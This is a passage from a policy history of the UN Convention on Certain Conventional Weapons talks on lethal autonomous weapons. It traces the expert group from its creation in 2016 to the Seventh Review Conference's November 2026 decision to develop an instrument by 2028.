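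The contrast holds for 2003, but the earlier group did not begin with authority to negotiate. Maresca, a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recounts the change in *A new protocol on explosive remnants of war*. The Second Review Conference set up the group in December 2001 to examine the legal, technical, military and humanitarian aspects of various proposals. The next month, a British defence minister told parliament that the group's job was "to discuss ways and means" of dealing with the problem, according to Hansard (2002). The group met for five weeks in 2002 and then reported that it was ready to negotiate. The parties approved a negotiating mandate on 13 December 2002.

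Even then the parties had not settled whether the result would be legally binding. A UN press release quoted in Acronym Institute's *CCW Meeting Embraces Talks on Explosive Remnants of War* (2003) referred to negotiating "a legally binding instrument". But United Nations' *Summary Record of the 2nd Meeting* (2003) shows that the American delegate had said the day before that the mandate left this open. The United States preferred a political document, which it thought states could finish sooner. Nearly all the other parties wanted a protocol, and the Americans accepted one only at the last session, after changes to the text.

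So a vague mandate could become more specific, and Article 36's *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016) reasonably pointed out that earlier GGEs had led to binding protocols. But the group on explosive remnants had some advantages. The ICRC had proposed the main elements of a protocol before the group existed, and a Dutch working paper to structure the discussions had 26 co-sponsors, including Britain and the United States. The remnants were already killing civilians, so states did not have to debate whether they existed. The core obligations were to clear them, warn people and share information, none of which required a state to give up a weapon.

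The proposals closest to what campaigners wanted for LAWS were much less successful. Switzerland wanted all new submunitions, the bomblets inside cluster weapons, to have self-destruct mechanisms, but China, Russia and Pakistan objected to the cost. The ICRC wanted to ban the use of submunitions against military targets in or near concentrations of civilians. Russia, the United States and others replied that existing targeting law was adequate, much as Britain and others would argue about autonomous weapons in 2016. The negotiating mandate covered neither restriction, and the measures in Protocol V for making munitions more reliable are voluntary.

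The same GGE had also been considering anti-vehicle mines since 2002, and continued in 2003 and 2004 without agreeing to begin negotiations.

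## How did the Review Conference create the group, and what has it produced?

The preparatory committee for the Fifth Review Conference met in Geneva from 31 August to 2 September 2016 under Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists the committee's recommendations, which were procedural: an agenda, rules of procedure, a programme of work and a slate of officers. The April text had left the length of the GGE's meetings to consultations, and governments did not settle it until December.

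The conference ran from 12 to 16 December, with Janjua again presiding. Delegations came from 89 of the 123 parties and from 13 states that were not, or not yet, bound by the treaty.

### Russia's objection and China's paper

Russia again argued that a GGE was premature. In April it had complained that governments did not agree on what the subject was. Supporters could cite this disagreement as a reason to create the group, since resolving it would be one of the group's main tasks.

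Russia nevertheless let the decision through by making no formal objection. The Conference decided by consensus and its Final Document records no vote, so Russia did not "abstain", as some accounts say. It had already joined the consensus in April, and the proposed group had only a one-year mandate, which Russia could refuse to renew the following November.

China, the other doubter in April, submitted a position paper in favour of a legally binding instrument. It had in mind a protocol on the use of LAWS, like the one on blinding lasers. China's position was closer to the campaigners' than that of any other major military power, but a protocol on use would still leave states free to develop and build the weapons, and the campaign did not count China among the supporters of a ban.

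By the end of the conference the campaign counted 19 states in favor of a ban, up from 14 in April, with the addition of Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Venezuela. The figure of 16 that also circulates counts only the CCW parties among them. Egypt had signed the treaty but not ratified it, while Ghana and Zimbabwe had done neither and attended as observers. About one party in eight therefore wanted a ban, far too few to expect a mandate to negotiate one even if the CCW had decided by majority.

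### Decision 1

On Friday 16 December the conference adopted nine decisions. The first established an open-ended GGE on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", wording the parties had argued over in 2013. The group would meet for ten days in 2017, follow the April recommendations, and report to the parties' annual meeting on 22 to 24 November. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador, would chair it.

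The ten days of meetings were a third of the six weeks that campaigners had hoped for. The conference approved no meetings for 2018, so the group would need a new mandate after its first year. Its second session would end on 17 November, only five days before the parties met to consider its report.

The United States did not get the document of best practices for weapon reviews it had asked for either. None of the nine decisions started work on one, and the final declaration only urged states that did not yet review their new weapons to begin.

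The first session would take place from 24 to 28 April if the funds were in place by 1 March, and otherwise from 21 to 25 August. Countries that take part in CCW meetings share the costs, and under new UN accounting rules the money had to be available 90 days before a meeting began.

### Why the group met only in November 2017

The money did not arrive in time for April or August because several governments, notably Brazil, were behind with their contributions. The UN cancelled the session, and the group lost five of its ten days before it had ever met. On 21 August, the day the session should have opened, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies published an open letter to the CCW about the dangers of autonomous weapons, in which they regretted that a small number of states had failed to pay.

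The group finally met from 13 to 17 November, and delegations resumed their April 2016 argument over definitions. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper for the session, proposed that the group identify the weapons' characteristics rather than negotiate a definition. On the Wednesday, Gill led an open exchange on his own discussion paper. Acheson, a campaigner, reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (2017) that most states wanted the group to continue in 2018 with a mandate for concrete results, and that a majority saw a legally binding instrument as the best option. Only a small minority demanded a ban in late 2017, so a state could want a binding instrument without demanding a ban.

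The group's report was far more limited. It concluded that the CCW was an appropriate place for the subject, that international humanitarian law (IHL) applied fully to LAWS, that states remained responsible for any weapon they deployed, and that the group's work should not hamper civilian research. Biontino had thought delegations generally accepted most of this in 2016, but now every government present had approved it in writing. The group had no working definition of LAWS, and it asked for ten more days of meetings in 2018.

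### From guiding principles to a draft text

The group's best-known early product is a list of 11 guiding principles, which it completed in August 2019 and the parties endorsed that November. The first principle, quoted in the United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), is that IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". Under other principles, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states should review new weapons and guard them against hacking and theft.

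The principle on human control is the one that bears on the April 2016 dispute, and it is closer to the American position. Under it, "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon's use is lawful. A government could satisfy this principle by testing a weapon carefully before deployment. Article 36 had wanted a person to judge each attack, but the principle does not require that. The United States likewise argued in its commentary that what IHL requires often depends on how a weapon is used, and that the group should therefore study how armed forces had already used autonomous functions.

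The principles were not binding, and supporters of a treaty wanted to go further. The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, did not agree to negotiate one and gave the group another ten days. In March 2023 a State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that treaty negotiations were "likely to fail" while governments disagreed so fundamentally about the purpose of negotiating. The spokesperson said the group should first clarify how existing law already restricts autonomous weapons, using a proposal that the United States had made in 2022 with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and that only then could it responsibly develop a treaty.

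In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite mandate, which a United Nations (2025) document reproduces. The group was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The text also based the group's authority on Decision 1 and the April 2016 recommendations. "Instrument" covers anything from a treaty to a political declaration, so both camps could accept it. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States agreed that the mandate pointed towards producing an instrument, and included non-binding instruments among the proposals under discussion.

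Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador, chaired the group for the next three years. He worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. It remained provisional throughout, and the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the caveat that no part had consensus until every part did. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states took that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring project.

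The parties' annual meeting in between did little to help. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegations skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

### The elements of September 2026

On 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's final session, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put the text in doubt. The group still adopted it. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of a preparatory meeting the following week congratulated in den Bosch on reaching consensus.

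The fullest account of the contents is in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article based on the UN documents from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The elements describe a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without operator intervention, and that may kill. They exclude systems where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time of the strike.

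After ten years the group had agreed on a description of these weapons that was much closer to the Swiss or ICRC approach of 2016 than to the British one. A weapon can meet it without understanding a commander's intentions. Israel's Harpy seems to fall within it, since the crew does not choose which radar it strikes or when. However, governments had agreed to this broad description in a text that prohibited very little.

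According to the elements, states should use LAWS under a responsible human chain of command and set suitable limits on types of target, duration, area and scale. Where feasible, people should be able to stop or disable the weapon. States should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily. Several of these points resemble Moyes's 2016 proposals, but he wanted them to be conditions for a weapon to be lawful at all.

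The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the group had not agreed on any specific prohibitions or restrictions and had mostly restated general principles of international humanitarian law. In particular, it objected that the final text did not include a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict, despite broad support for one. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

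### What states wanted from the Seventh Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, with Julien Thöni of Switzerland presiding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. In 2016, participants had agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist. By 2026, activists claimed that drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflicts, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

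*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to negotiate a new protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027. The seven states argued that governments should deal with the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of holding another round of discussion first. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower timetable offered by the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee responsible.

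The United States proposed a non-binding document. In a paper of 4 November it argued that states could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratifications. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It and Britain had made essentially the same argument about legal limits in 2016. In 2023 the United States had treated a treaty as something that might come later, but by 2026 it preferred a non-binding document instead.

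| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Far more states supported binding rules than in 2016, though the totals depend on what is counted. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference, and Reuters reported about 100. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, puts the campaign's worldwide count at 130; the difference presumably comes from states that did not speak in Geneva or do not belong to the CCW. On 29 October,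 163 states had voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution urging the CCW parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. That is a looser demand than a treaty, which may be why it drew more votes. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, whose paper ten years earlier had favoured a binding protocol.

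These figures are not directly comparable with the 19 of 2016. Those 19 wanted a ban on all autonomous weapons, while many of the later supporters wanted a treaty that would prohibit some and regulate the rest.

### The last night

Russia delayed the opening of the conference in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, although the 2016 conference had adopted both. Closed meetings had to replace some of the formal ones.

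Løvold (2026) describes the drafting through the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, and part of his account rests on what delegates murmured in the corridors, but the news agencies reported the same central dispute. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of Schialer's text were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the drafters tried three successively weaker versions: a "framework protocol", then a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol.

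At about 2 a.m. the draft mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

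Under the decision, the GGE is to develop by consensus an instrument that sets out how IHL applies to LAWS and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its 2028 report, it must recommend to the parties what legal status the instrument should have, including whether they should adopt it as a binding protocol. 日本時事新聞 and the Associated Press both report that the decision provides for two more years of work but doesn't commit states to negotiating a treaty or settle whether the instrument will be binding.

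Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States had got what they wanted, which seems right about Russia but only partly right about the United States. The United States got its ten days a year and avoided a treaty mandate, but it did not get the five years or the expressly non-binding document it had asked for. The group now has to write an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate required only the elements of one. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility".

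In *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, Thöni called the outcome proof that multilateral diplomacy could still produce results. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to start a separate process outside the CCW, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions. Japan had argued for staying within the CCW in 2024, when it told the UN that effective rules needed the participation of all the states with advanced technology.

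The group's next session begins on 1 March 2027. The UN estimates the cost of ten days of meetings at $348,700, and the parties have also agreed to pay for one more full-time staff member.
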